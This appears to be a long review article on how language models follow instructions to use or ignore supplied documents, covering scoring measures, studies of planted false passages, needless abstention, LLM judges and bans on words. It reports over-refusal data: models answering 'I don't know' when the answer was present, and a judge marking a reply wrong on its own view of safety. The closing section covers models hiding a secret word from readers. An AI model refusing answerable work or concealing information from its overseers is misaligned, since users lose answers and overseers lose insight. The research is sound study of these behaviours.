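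Zhou and colleagues had people check a sample of 1,000 altered passages. The checkers judged whether each passage supported the planted answer, still concerned the same relation, read fluently and did not give away the correct answer. Of these passages, 88.1% met all four criteria. Dropping the rest widened the gap between the two instructions only from 12.3 to 12.8 percentage points, so the faulty passages did not cause it.

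### Pair accuracy and misleading rate

*Controllable Context Sensitivity* scores the two instructions together. Its measure, pair accuracy, is the share of items that a model answers correctly both when told to follow the context and when told to ignore it. As before, *a(q, c)* is the passage's answer to question *q* and *a(q, ε)* is the answer without a passage. Let *r(follow)* and *r(ignore)* be the model's replies under the two instructions, and let *S* be the set of test items. Then

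*pair accuracy = (1/|S|) Σ 1[r(follow) = a(q, c)] × 1[r(ignore) = a(q, ε)]*

Here *|S|* is the number of items, and *1[…]* equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, an item counts as correct only if both replies are right. A model that always copies from the passage gets half of all replies right but has a pair accuracy of zero.

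A model that never uses the passage also gets this score, so pair accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Pair accuracy also doesn't measure what the model does with no rule, and it counts an obedient but wrong reply, such as "Michelangelo" under "ignore", as a failure. Wu and colleagues use an even stricter score, which counts a question only if the model answers correctly under each of three source rules and with matching, conflicting and irrelevant passages.

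Zhou and colleagues measure how often a false passage displaces a correct answer. Their misleading rate is, among questions that a model answered correctly closed-book, the share for which an altered passage makes it give the planted answer. If *K* is the set of those questions, then

*misleading rate = (1/|K|) Σ 1[reply matches the planted answer and not the correct one]*

The sum runs over the questions in *K*, and testers calculate the rate separately for each instruction. The rate leaves out every reply that gives both answers or neither. A model that answered "I don't know" to every altered passage would have a rate of zero, which would be misleading because the model would be useless. The rate also excludes questions that the model got wrong closed-book, where a good passage could have helped. Since *K* differs from model to model, a lower rate doesn't mean that one model is more accurate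 than another.

The name "misleading rate" can also cause confusion. Under "answer from the passage even if it seems mistaken", the planted answer is the obedient one, so a perfectly obedient model would have a misleading rate of 100%. The rate measures how much factual accuracy is lost under a source rule. It also measures disobedience only when the instruction is to ignore the passage.

The older memorization ratio excludes replies that match neither the model's original answer nor the planted one. A model that gives its original answer 10 times, the planted one 10 times and something else 80 times therefore gets the same 50% as one that splits all its replies evenly between the two answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that a very low ratio may mean only that the model never knew the original answer, which is another reason to filter the questions first.

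### Replies that are hard to score

Replies that match neither the model's own answer nor the document's can be common. When Jeripity Venkata had models state their own answer and then showed them a contradicting document, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in 25.5% of cases, against 0.7% to 5.9% for the other four models. Jeripity Venkata ran the analysis four ways, leaving these replies out or counting them as a separate category, as keeping the model's own answer, or as following the document. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the link between how famous a fact was and how often the model resisted the document was statistically significant in only two of the four analyses.

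A reply that matches neither the original answer nor the planted one may be an abstention, a third answer or a correct answer in unexpected words. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies to passages with swapped names. Nearly half gave an answer that wasn't in the passage, but a fifth were versions of the original or planted answer that exact matching had missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

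Looser matching creates its own errors, such as counting a name that appears in the reply only to be ruled out. Jeripity Venkata's program ignored words shorter than six letters, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that it could miss short surnames. With a lower limit, the program might have wrongly counted "Leeds" as a match for "Lee".

Zhou and colleagues checked their matching program against human readers on 450 replies, and the two agreed on 94.2%. Of the 26 errors, 12 came from aliases or formatting, 7 from hedged replies, 5 from replies with several names and 2 from explanations. The program did worst on the 150 replies it matched to neither answer, 15 of which committed to one. The sample had equal numbers of each label, so agreement across all replies could be higher or lower.

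A reply such as "The passage says Raphael, but it was Leonardo" counts as obeying only if the instruction allowed corrections, so testers have to decide whether it did before they score. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model choose between its own answer, the planted answer and "Uncertain". This gives every reply one clear label, but the options show the model its own answer and leave no room for a qualified reply, so the score may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

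Testers can also have another language model judge the replies. A judge can recognise "the painter of *The School of Athens*" as Raphael, which a search for the name would miss. It needs to be given the instruction, the passage and both candidate answers, because a judge given only the passage and the reply will mark a model wrong for correctly ignoring the passage. A judge may also mark "Raphael" as an error simply because it is false. Testers therefore need to check a judge against human readers, as they would a matching program, and break down the results by instruction.

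### A worked example

Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions, and each question comes with a document that contradicts the model's answer. When told to follow the document, the model gives only the document's answer 96 times. When told to ignore the document, it gives its own answer 60 times.

| Measure | Follow the document | Ignore the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obedience | 96% | 60% |
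| Factual accuracy | at most 4% | 60% |
| Misleading rate | 96% | at most 40% |

Average obedience is (96 + 60) / 2 = 78%. That sounds as if the model could switch sources for about three-quarters of the questions, but pair accuracy must be lower. The model fails 4 questions under one instruction and 40 under the other. If the 4 are among the 40, it fails 40 questions at least once, and pair accuracy is 60%. If there is no overlap, it fails 44, and pair accuracy is 56%. In general, with *F* for obedience under "follow" and *I* for obedience under "ignore", both as fractions,

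*F + I − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of F and I*

with a minimum of zero. A reader can use this to estimate pair accuracy when a paper reports only the two separate scores.

Every planted answer is false, so under "follow" only the other four replies could be true, and factual accuracy is at most 4%. A perfectly obedient model would score 0% under "follow" and 100% under "ignore", averaging 50%. A higher average on this test would mean that the model had disobeyed.

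The misleading rate under "ignore" depends on how many of the 40 replies that didn't give the model's own answer gave the planted one. If all 40 did, the rate is 40%. If 30 did and the other 10 were abstentions, the rate is 30%, but obedience as scored here is still 60%.

### Judging a claim that a model "follows context"

- Could the model answer the questions without the document, and how many questions were left after filtering?
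- How often did the model give the document's answer when the prompt had no source rule?
- Did the testers also tell the model to ignore the same passages, and what was the pair accuracy?
- Did they swap names or write fluent passages, and did anyone check that the planted answers were believable?
- How many replies gave both answers or neither, and how did the testers count them?
- How often did the matching program or judge model agree with human readers?
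- Does "accuracy" mean giving the document's answer or the true one?

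## Telling a model to use only the document or to set it aside

The effect of a source rule depends on what the model would have done without one. To see what models do without a rule, Jeripity Venkata put a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions and gave no instruction about how to use it. The questions were split equally among obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, judged by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

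Two further versions included the model's closed-book answer. In one, the prompt quoted the answer ("You said...") before the false sentence. In the other, the answer appeared as the model's previous message in the conversation, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The table gives the percentage of replies that adopted the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | Prompt quotes the earlier answer | Earlier answer is the model's own message |
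| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

One unsupported sentence was nearly always enough to make a model adopt the false answer. Ignorance of the subject doesn't explain this, because even on well-known subjects Llama adopted the false answer 72% of the time and every other model did so at least 94% of the time.

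Most models were less likely to switch to a false answer after an earlier answer in their own words, especially on facts they were likely to know. Claude switched on 95.3% of obscure questions but only 71.7% of well-known ones, and GPT-5.5's rates were almost the same. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's hardly changed. DeepSeek's overall rate was low partly because some of its replies gave neither answer.

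Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the last two columns to the structure of the conversation, and argues that the proprietary models don't treat a quoted answer as a commitment. But the wording also differed. Only the version with the model's own message said that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more careful. Either way, the last column matches what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and then pastes in a document. If the document should override the model's earlier answer, the user should say so.

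Models also add their own knowledge when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models 2 to 50 short facts from a Wikipedia article and asked, "With this information, tell me about" the article's subject. Given four facts about the Boeing 717, GPT-4o repeated them and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers. With 50 facts, on average a third of the sentences in the answers had no support in the list. The share was 28% for Claude 3 Opus and 51% for Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft.

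These models are from 2024. Adding sentences didn't violate the instruction, because "with this information" doesn't forbid other information. But the additions show how much leakage (content from a source the user wanted to exclude) a "document only" rule has to prevent. Such leakage is also harder to notice than a wrong director, since the added sentence may well be true.

### "Use your own knowledge"

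Jeripity Venkata then took 100 of the questions and put the false sentence into two prompts, one that told the model to answer only from the document and one that told it to use its own knowledge. In the paper's main comparison, every model gave the false answer 100% of the time under "document only". Under "own knowledge", the rate was 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. Gemini had earlier accepted the false sentence almost every time, even after giving a different answer itself, but it usually set the sentence aside when told to use its own knowledge.

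These percentages appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer. The paper also breaks the "own knowledge" results down by how well known the subject was, and those figures add up to lower totals. The two sets of numbers agree if the 100 replies from each model divide as follows:

| Model | False answer | Model's own answer | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
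| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time, but a reconstruction from rounded figures suggests it did so for only 61 questions out of 100. Many of the "neither" replies are probably wrong guesses on questions the model couldn't have answered anyway, because nobody filtered the questions and Claude got only 52.0% of the full set right closed-book. The instruction reliably stopped the three proprietary models from repeating the false answer, but it couldn't give them the correct one.

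Those three models repeated the false answer mostly on obscure questions, 4 out of 34 for each model, against 0 or 1 out of 33 on well-known ones. If a model has no answer of its own, the name in the document may be the only one it can give. That explanation fits DeepSeek and Llama less well, since they repeated the false answer on 13 and 9 of the 33 well-known questions. Jeripity Venkata suggests that instruction tuning makes proprietary models both more likely to follow the document by default and better at disregarding it when asked, but two open models are too few to establish that.

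A bare sentence about a film director is also easy to dismiss, particularly as the "own knowledge" prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used passages that are harder to dismiss. They collected questions for which existing sources support different answers, and kept those that a model answered consistently across several rewordings. They then gave the model a passage that supported its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One question was what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's answer is a boulder, a plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party. The model had to explain its reasoning and choose among four options.

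When GPT-5.2 was told to use only its own knowledge, it chose its own answer 89.2% of the time with a passage supporting that answer, 71.8% with an implausible passage contradicting it and 33.7% with a plausible one contradicting it. Random choice would give 25%. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed the scores, but the contradicting passages still lowered them.

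Comparing GPT-5.5's 5 false answers out of 100 with GPT-5.2's 33.7% therefore doesn't measure progress between the two versions. A developer who wants an independent opinion on a persuasive document should expect a result closer to GPT-5.2's until a test with similar documents shows otherwise. Removing the document is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

### "Use the document"

Following the document was easier than setting it aside. But in Jeripity Venkata's test, most models adopted nearly every false sentence without being told to, so only Llama had much room to follow the document more closely when instructed.

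Sun and colleagues found more resistance. All six of their models did worse under "document only" when the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower with the implausible passage than with the supporting one. The difference in findings is probably due to the content, since a film could easily have had another director, but a dance party on Phobos conflicts with much of what a model has learned.

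The conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge made almost no difference when the task was to copy out the sentence that answered the question. This suggests that anyone who needs a document's exact claim could ask for the relevant sentence first and then for the answer. Repeating the passage raised scores under "document only" at least as much as adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model. When the model was supposed to use its own knowledge, the added explanations hurt its performance more than repetition did.

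The largest recent comparison is Zhou and colleagues' test of fifteen systems. Seven are commercial or very large models accessed through an API, four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four are search agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers turned off live search and supplied the passages themselves.

Their "strict" instruction told the model to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth" and to answer concisely even if they seemed mistaken. The "soft" instruction let the model answer from its own knowledge when the documents contradicted well-known facts. In one example, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider*, which Llama 3 8B could give from its own knowledge, but an altered passage pointed to *Uncharted*. The model answered *Tomb Raider* under the "soft" instruction and *Uncharted* under the "strict" one.

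The table shows the misleading rate, which is how often a model gave the planted answer to a question it had answered correctly without a document. Each figure is an average over the group and over three positions of the answer in the passage.

| Group | TriviaQA, strict | TriviaQA, soft | HotpotQA, strict | HotpotQA, soft | SearchQA, strict | SearchQA, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
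| API models | 21.9 | 9.8 | 25.5 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| Open models, 7–9B | 37.0 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 25.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Search agents | 48.0 | 37.6 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |

Over all fifteen systems, the gap between the two instructions was modest, at 10.9 to 13.5 points depending on the set of questions. It had the same direction for every system, and also on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. In a check on two models, two rewordings of each instruction changed the gap by at most 1.6 points. Among the API models on TriviaQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates under "strict" (12.6% to 19.1%, depending on position) and HY4-Preview had the highest (26.8% to 32.5%).

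The search agents often gave the planted answer, even under "soft". Their training may have taught them to trust what a search returns, but they differ from the other systems in more than training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

The misleading rate counts only planted answers, so the remainder includes abstentions and unrelated errors as well as correct answers from memory. The 21.9% therefore doesn't show that API models disobeyed "strict" in nearly four-fifths of cases. Zhou and colleagues list hedging and document-following among their diagnostics, but report no values for the fifteen systems. Also, "primary" doesn't mean "only", so a model that was given one passage that conflicted with the rest of the evidence and chose the better-supported answer may not have broken the rule.

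### Why the rates are so far apart

Even with those allowances, a rate of about 20% under an instruction to trust the documents looks strange next to 98% with no instruction. One obvious difference is that Zhou and colleagues kept only questions the model could answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata's set includes many it couldn't. This could matter because a model should give up a guess more readily than an answer it knows.

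Judging by Jeripity Venkata's own figures, this seems to explain only a little of the gap. When the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book, and Claude on 93.2%. Llama did behave as expected, adopting 56.6% of false answers on questions it had answered correctly, compared with 83.0% on the rest.

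The difference between the passages probably matters more. Jeripity Venkata's "document" is a single sentence on its own. Zhou and colleagues changed one statement in a longer text, so other details could still support the correct answer, and they presented that text alongside other passages.

A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B 500 TriviaQA questions with short passages, screened so that the correct answer's wording didn't appear in the altered version. Under "strict", the misleading rate was 64.5% for Llama and 63.8% for Qwen3. In the main TriviaQA test, the same models averaged 38.3% and 33.5%.

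The smaller experiment also used compressed versions of the models and a different selection of questions, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the screening. But the direction of the difference fits the earlier finding that leftover clues make a false passage less convincing. Zhou and colleagues' main test is closer to a system that retrieves several real passages, one of which is wrong, while Jeripity Venkata's is closer to a user who states a false fact and asks a question about it.

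Under "strict", the false statement also misled models most often when it came near the end of the passage. Averaged over the fifteen systems on TriviaQA, the misleading rate was 37.0% near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on the other two question sets. In a separate check on 300 questions for each of two models, the rate under "strict" was 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle. The difference between beginning and middle was too small to distinguish from chance, as were all the differences under "soft".

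Tao and colleagues saw a different preference when they asked for a description rather than a short answer. With 25 or more facts in the prompt, GPT-4o drew most heavily on the first quarter of the list. So no single position is best for the passage the model should follow, and a tester should try that passage in several places.

The strict instruction also had no measurable benefit when the documents were correct. In the smaller experiment, Llama 3 8B was given unaltered passages for questions it had failed without documents. It answered 70.4% of them correctly under the "strict" instruction and 72.4% under "soft". For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 73.0% and 72.9%. On general knowledge questions, telling these models to trust the documents made false passages more harmful without making true ones more useful. These results aren't a reason to drop the strict instruction where the document itself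 determines the answer, as a lease or a returns policy does.

### Obedient abstention and needless abstention

A "document only" rule should also make the model decline when the document doesn't contain the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The model abstained in all 147 runs when given three true passages on unrelated subjects. It answered the same questions correctly in 83.7% of runs when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge.

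The 147 runs cover only 37 different questions, on subjects such as the Eiffel Tower, and test a single small model. Within those limits, the model obeyed about as completely as it could. Whether it obeyed too much depends on what the developer wanted. Under the rule in the prompt, abstaining was the correct reply, and an answer from memory would have been leakage. If the developer wanted users to get an answer whenever the model had one, the prompt should have said "document first" instead of "document only".

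That mistake lowers accuracy even when the search works normally. With the passages the system retrieved, the model answered correctly in 77.6% of runs, about six percentage points less than with no passages. For example, when asked what team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant passage. The six-point difference is only approximate because the prompt without passages needed different instructions.

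Fasolino concludes that the model obeys the rule absolutely, but the runs with altered passages don't support that. A program swapped names and numbers in the passages or inserted a "not". When it altered all three passages, the model repeated an altered detail in only 15.2% of replies and abstained in 62.9%. Some edits left nonsense such as "Madrid, Germany", and not every edit changed the fact in question, so abstaining may often have been sensible. Still, Jeripity Venkata's models almost always accepted a false sentence under a similar rule.

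A model could abstain and still repeat the false information. Across all the altered passages, 57.6% of the replies that repeated an altered detail also said that there wasn't enough information. A developer who counts such replies as safe refusals would miss that they still show users the false detail.

A model abstains needlessly when it declines to answer even though the answer is in the passage. Wu and colleagues looked for this where the passage agreed with the model's memory. For each model and question set, they sampled 100 questions that the model got wrong under "document only" but right when it could also use its memory. The table shows the percentage of these failures in which the model said "I don't know". URAQ is the researchers' own question set.

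| Model | URAQ | DisentQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 70 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 84 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97 | 98 | 95 |

In a selected group of failures, the larger model in each family abstained more often than the smaller one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the rule lowered accuracy by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and up to 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B when a good passage was available.

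Wu and colleagues suggest that training has made the models more likely to refuse than to guess. Some of the refusals may come less from caution than from following the instruction literally. If a question takes several steps and the passage leaves one to general knowledge, a model told to use only the passage would have to break that instruction to answer. A developer can reduce such refusals by explicitly allowing ordinary background knowledge, provided the decisive fact comes from the document.

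Telling a model that it may answer from memory doesn't guarantee that it will. When Wu and colleagues gave models only irrelevant passages and allowed them to answer from memory, the models often answered "no", "none" or "0". Jeripity Venkata cites similar results from Cheng and colleagues (2024), who added unrelated text to questions that six models could answer and found that the models failed to use their memory in over 60% of cases. A prompt that allows answers from memory therefore needs separate tests that pair questions the model can answer from memory with passages that don't help.

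### Following several rules with one model

The shoe shop needs one rule, but a general assistant has to follow whichever rule a user chooses. Wu and colleagues tested whether four models could follow the rules "document only", "document first" and "memory first". They combined each rule with a passage that agreed with the model's knowledge, one that contradicted it, or only irrelevant passages. Each prompt contained at most one relevant passage, and they increased the number of irrelevant ones in steps, to as many as 1,000 short passages for URAQ.

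On the strict overall score, which requires a model to get all nine combinations right, none of the four models reached 50% on any question set, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes came close to zero. URAQ was the hardest set, and Qwen2.5 72B, the best model, scored up to 44.4 points lower on it than on the other two. URAQ questions take four steps of reasoning, so some failures there may be due more to reasoning errors than to breaking the source rules.

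A model can score 50% overall and still follow any single rule fairly well, because the overall score counts only the questions on which it succeeds in all nine combinations. If errors were independent, a model that succeeded 90% of the time in each combination would succeed in all nine on about 39% of questions (0.9⁹). An overall score of 50% would require about 93% in each. Errors usually cluster on hard questions, so the actual rates may differ.

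The separate results for the two model families are more useful for choosing a model, because the families reacted in opposite ways to the same rule. When a HotpotQA passage contradicted the models' knowledge, switching from the more permissive rules to "document only" lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by up to 10.2 points and raised Qwen2.5's by nearly 20.

The Llama and Qwen families differed even more when the passages were irrelevant, in which case the correct reply under "document only" is "I don't know". As the number of passages grew, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 60.1 points, while Qwen's barely changed. To score, a model also had to answer the same question correctly when given a good passage, so part of Llama's fall may come from failing to find that passage in a longer prompt.

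Wu and colleagues' explanation is that Llama depends more on context and has trouble using its memory, while Qwen uses memory well when allowed to. This doesn't fit the results easily, because a model that depends on context should do best when it is told to use only the context. A simpler reading is that Qwen2.5 follows that instruction more literally. That would explain why it did better with contradictory and irrelevant passages, and also why it often answered "I don't know" when the passage was good. A developer who switches from one family to the other would have to test the same prompt again.

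Larger models did better overall. The gain from the small to the large version was up to 37.7 points for Qwen and 36.3 for Llama on DisentQA. This gain shrank as the number of passages increased.

Some users want the model to tell them when sources disagree rather than choose between them. Sun and colleagues tested this by supplying one passage that agreed with the model and one that contradicted it. They expected the model to report both answers, and scored responses out of 100, penalising missing and superfluous answers. The six models scored between 41.2 and 60.9 when the contradiction was plausible, and between 46.3 and 67.1 when it was implausible. GPT-5.2, at 59.7 and 66.6, did no better than Qwen2.5 7B. The instructions didn't say which source to prefer, so the scores show that models often fail to report a conflict unprompted.

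### When the judge relies on its own knowledge

A model that grades another model's answers may also have to follow a source rule, judging each reply against a reference answer and setting aside what it learned about the subject in training. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o didn't always do this. They measured agreement on 50 examples with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders agree completely. Kappa was 0.90 between the human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans.

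In one case, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the reference answer was yes. The passage gave the same answer but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reply under evaluation repeated the passage, including the claim that most toothaches are treatable at home. GPT-4o, the judge, marked the reply as incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to decide whether the reply matched the reference.

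Fifty examples can show that this happens, but not how often. Sun and colleagues also warn that newer judges may be worse, citing GPT-5.2's steep drop when it had to use its own knowledge. That drop shows the opposite problem, because the model gave too much weight to the text in front of it. Its loss of about 31 points under "document only" supports the warning better, because in that task it relied on its own beliefs when it should have followed the text.

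Such errors bias a test of source rules in a predictable direction. When a passage has been altered, a model that obeys "document only" gives a false answer, and a judge that marks down false statements will count it as disobedient. The same judge will pass a model that obeys "own knowledge", because its answer is usually true. A tester relying on this judge could conclude that a model is bad at following documents and good at ignoring them when it does both equally well. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using multiple-choice questions for every task except copying.

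## Telling a model to leave something out

A model told to leave out one item must still use the rest of the document that contains it. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts in software code, found at least one negative instruction of some kind in roughly 31% of the prompts.

A ban normally has to name its target. "Do not mention the restocking fee" repeats the words "restocking fee" in a prompt whose returns page already contains them. A word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again, so naming the fee makes the model more likely to mention it, while "do not" makes it less likely. Kim's "sandwich" test used a single word, so it couldn't show when one effect outweighs the other.

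### Semantic pressure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested bans using 2,500 prompts. Each had one natural single-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___" or "Paris" for the capital of France. The prompts fell into five groups of 500: idioms, facts, common sense, descriptive prompts and surreal ones. Rana accepted a prompt only if another model gave the intended answer without having seen it.

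Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Rana asked it each question twice, requesting exactly one English word both times. The second version added a sentence forbidding the natural answer. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban, 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared.

To predict violations, Rana defines semantic pressure, *P₀*, as the probability that the answer's first word would be the forbidden word if nobody had forbidden it:

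*P₀ = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(end | prompt, v)*

The sum runs over the spellings *v* of the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. The first factor is the probability that the model writes that spelling, and the second is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris".

Rana then fitted a curve for the probability *p* of a violation:

*p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)*, where *σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

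If *P₀* is 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and *p* is about 6%. If *P₀* is 0.9, the expression is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and *p* is about 39%. The table compares the curve at the middle of each range of pressure with what Rana observed.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Curve at the midpoint | Observed violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5% |
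| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 44% |

The fit is reasonable but not close. Some of the gap in the last row arises because the row is represented by its midpoint, 0.9, while many of its prompts had a pressure well above that, and the curve reaches 45% at a pressure of 1. The curve explains 93% of the variation between the five averages, but a comparable measure of fit for single answers is only 0.165. A developer could therefore use it to estimate how often a class of bans will fail, but not to predict whether a particular ban will.

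Even at the highest pressure (0.8 to 1), where the model would otherwise have said the word most of the time, the ban worked more often than not. At the lowest pressure (below 0.2), Rana reports that the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on average in the 942 prompts that succeeded and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 that failed. Across all these prompts, the average probability rose by a little under one percentage point. Forbidding a word that the model was unlikely to use therefore didn't help on average, and for a few prompts it caused the violation.

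### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana used the logit lens to estimate, after each layer, how probable the forbidden word would be if the model had to answer at that point. The probability stayed close to zero up to layer 21 and rose in layers 22 to 27, where obedient and disobedient answers also diverged.

This is clearest in the high-pressure prompts. Without the ban, the probability of the word's first token reached 0.93 for prompts that later succeeded and 0.94 for those that later failed. With the ban, the probability rose and then fell to 0.22 in the successes, but rose to 0.86 in the failures.

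Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward component, which processes the result. Rana measured how much each component changed the forbidden word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In layer 27, the feed-forward component raised the logit more in failures (by 12.4) than in successes (by 9.7). Attention lowered it slightly less in failures (by 0.8) than in successes (by 1.2).

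To test whether these layers cause the outcome, Rana took 250 prompts and copied the model's internal state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying layers 0 to 17 changed nothing. Where the model had obeyed the ban, copying the last layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, because it undid the suppression. Where the model had broken the ban, copying layers 20 to 27 lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely in those layers.

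Just before answering, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word (such as "Paris") than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern can't identify a failure. A model presumably has to attend to a word to avoid it.

Whether the ban raised the word's probability is a better predictor, but still a weak one. The probability rose in 27% of failures (about 170) and 13% of successes (about 240), so the model still obeyed in more than half of the cases where it rose. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability substantially, but not enough to prevent the failure.

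Rana's first version had several technical errors and no check of how common these signs were among successes. Rana reran every experiment for the revised version, so figures quoted from the first are out of date.

The study covers one small model and requires one-word answers. A model told not to say "Paris" can't reply "the city on the Seine" in one word, so it has to give a wrong or strange answer. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model prioritized a correct answer, rather than because it couldn't suppress the word. Also, the forbidden word was likely because of the question, not because it appeared in a document. In a summary of the returns page, the text itself would make "restocking fee" more likely, but the model would have many ways to write around it. Rana's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to summaries.

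### Does a ban rebound after a distraction?

People told not to think of something, classically a white bear, may think of it more, an effect psychologists call "ironic rebound". Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts contained a topic, a banned word and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The filler was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive. For example, one prompt asked for text about farm animals, banned the word "sheep" and then discussed cows and pigs.

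They didn't have the models write anything. Instead, they measured how probable the forbidden word was after the filler, and compared this with its average probability after the longest fillers:

*Δ = log₂ p(word after this filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest fillers)*

A Δ of 3, for example, means the word is eight times as likely as after the longest fillers. Δ was positive for most models shortly after the ban. It was generally largest with related filler and smallest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

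A positive Δ means the word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it. It doesn't show that the ban made the word more likely than it would have been without a ban. Merely mentioning sheep could also produce a positive Δ, if the effect of the mention faded with distance. Mann and colleagues also prepared prompts without a ban, which would allow the direct comparison, but their main results use the word's likelihood long after the ban as the baseline.

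According to the abstract, rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but this is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler, the effect had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, had no instruction tuning, so there was little reason to expect them to obey.

Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the individual units of the attention component, one by one in Llama 3 8B. Fewer than 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for most of the effect, and the heads that most promoted the forbidden word were concentrated in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Rana, however, found the decisive difference near the end of the network. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so there is still no agreement on where the failure occurs.

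### Hints that leak without the word

Recent large models rarely use a word they have been told to leave out, but they can still hint at it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven of these models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. But when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about an old stringed instrument and a bow, and when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

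To measure such hints, Holtzman and West showed a model two stories with different secret words, named one of the words and asked which story it belonged to. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the model saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word. By default, each model read stories it had written itself. Holtzman and West also tried a stricter instruction, to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

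| Model | Right story, "don't reveal" | Right story, "actively hide" | Word named, "don't reveal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

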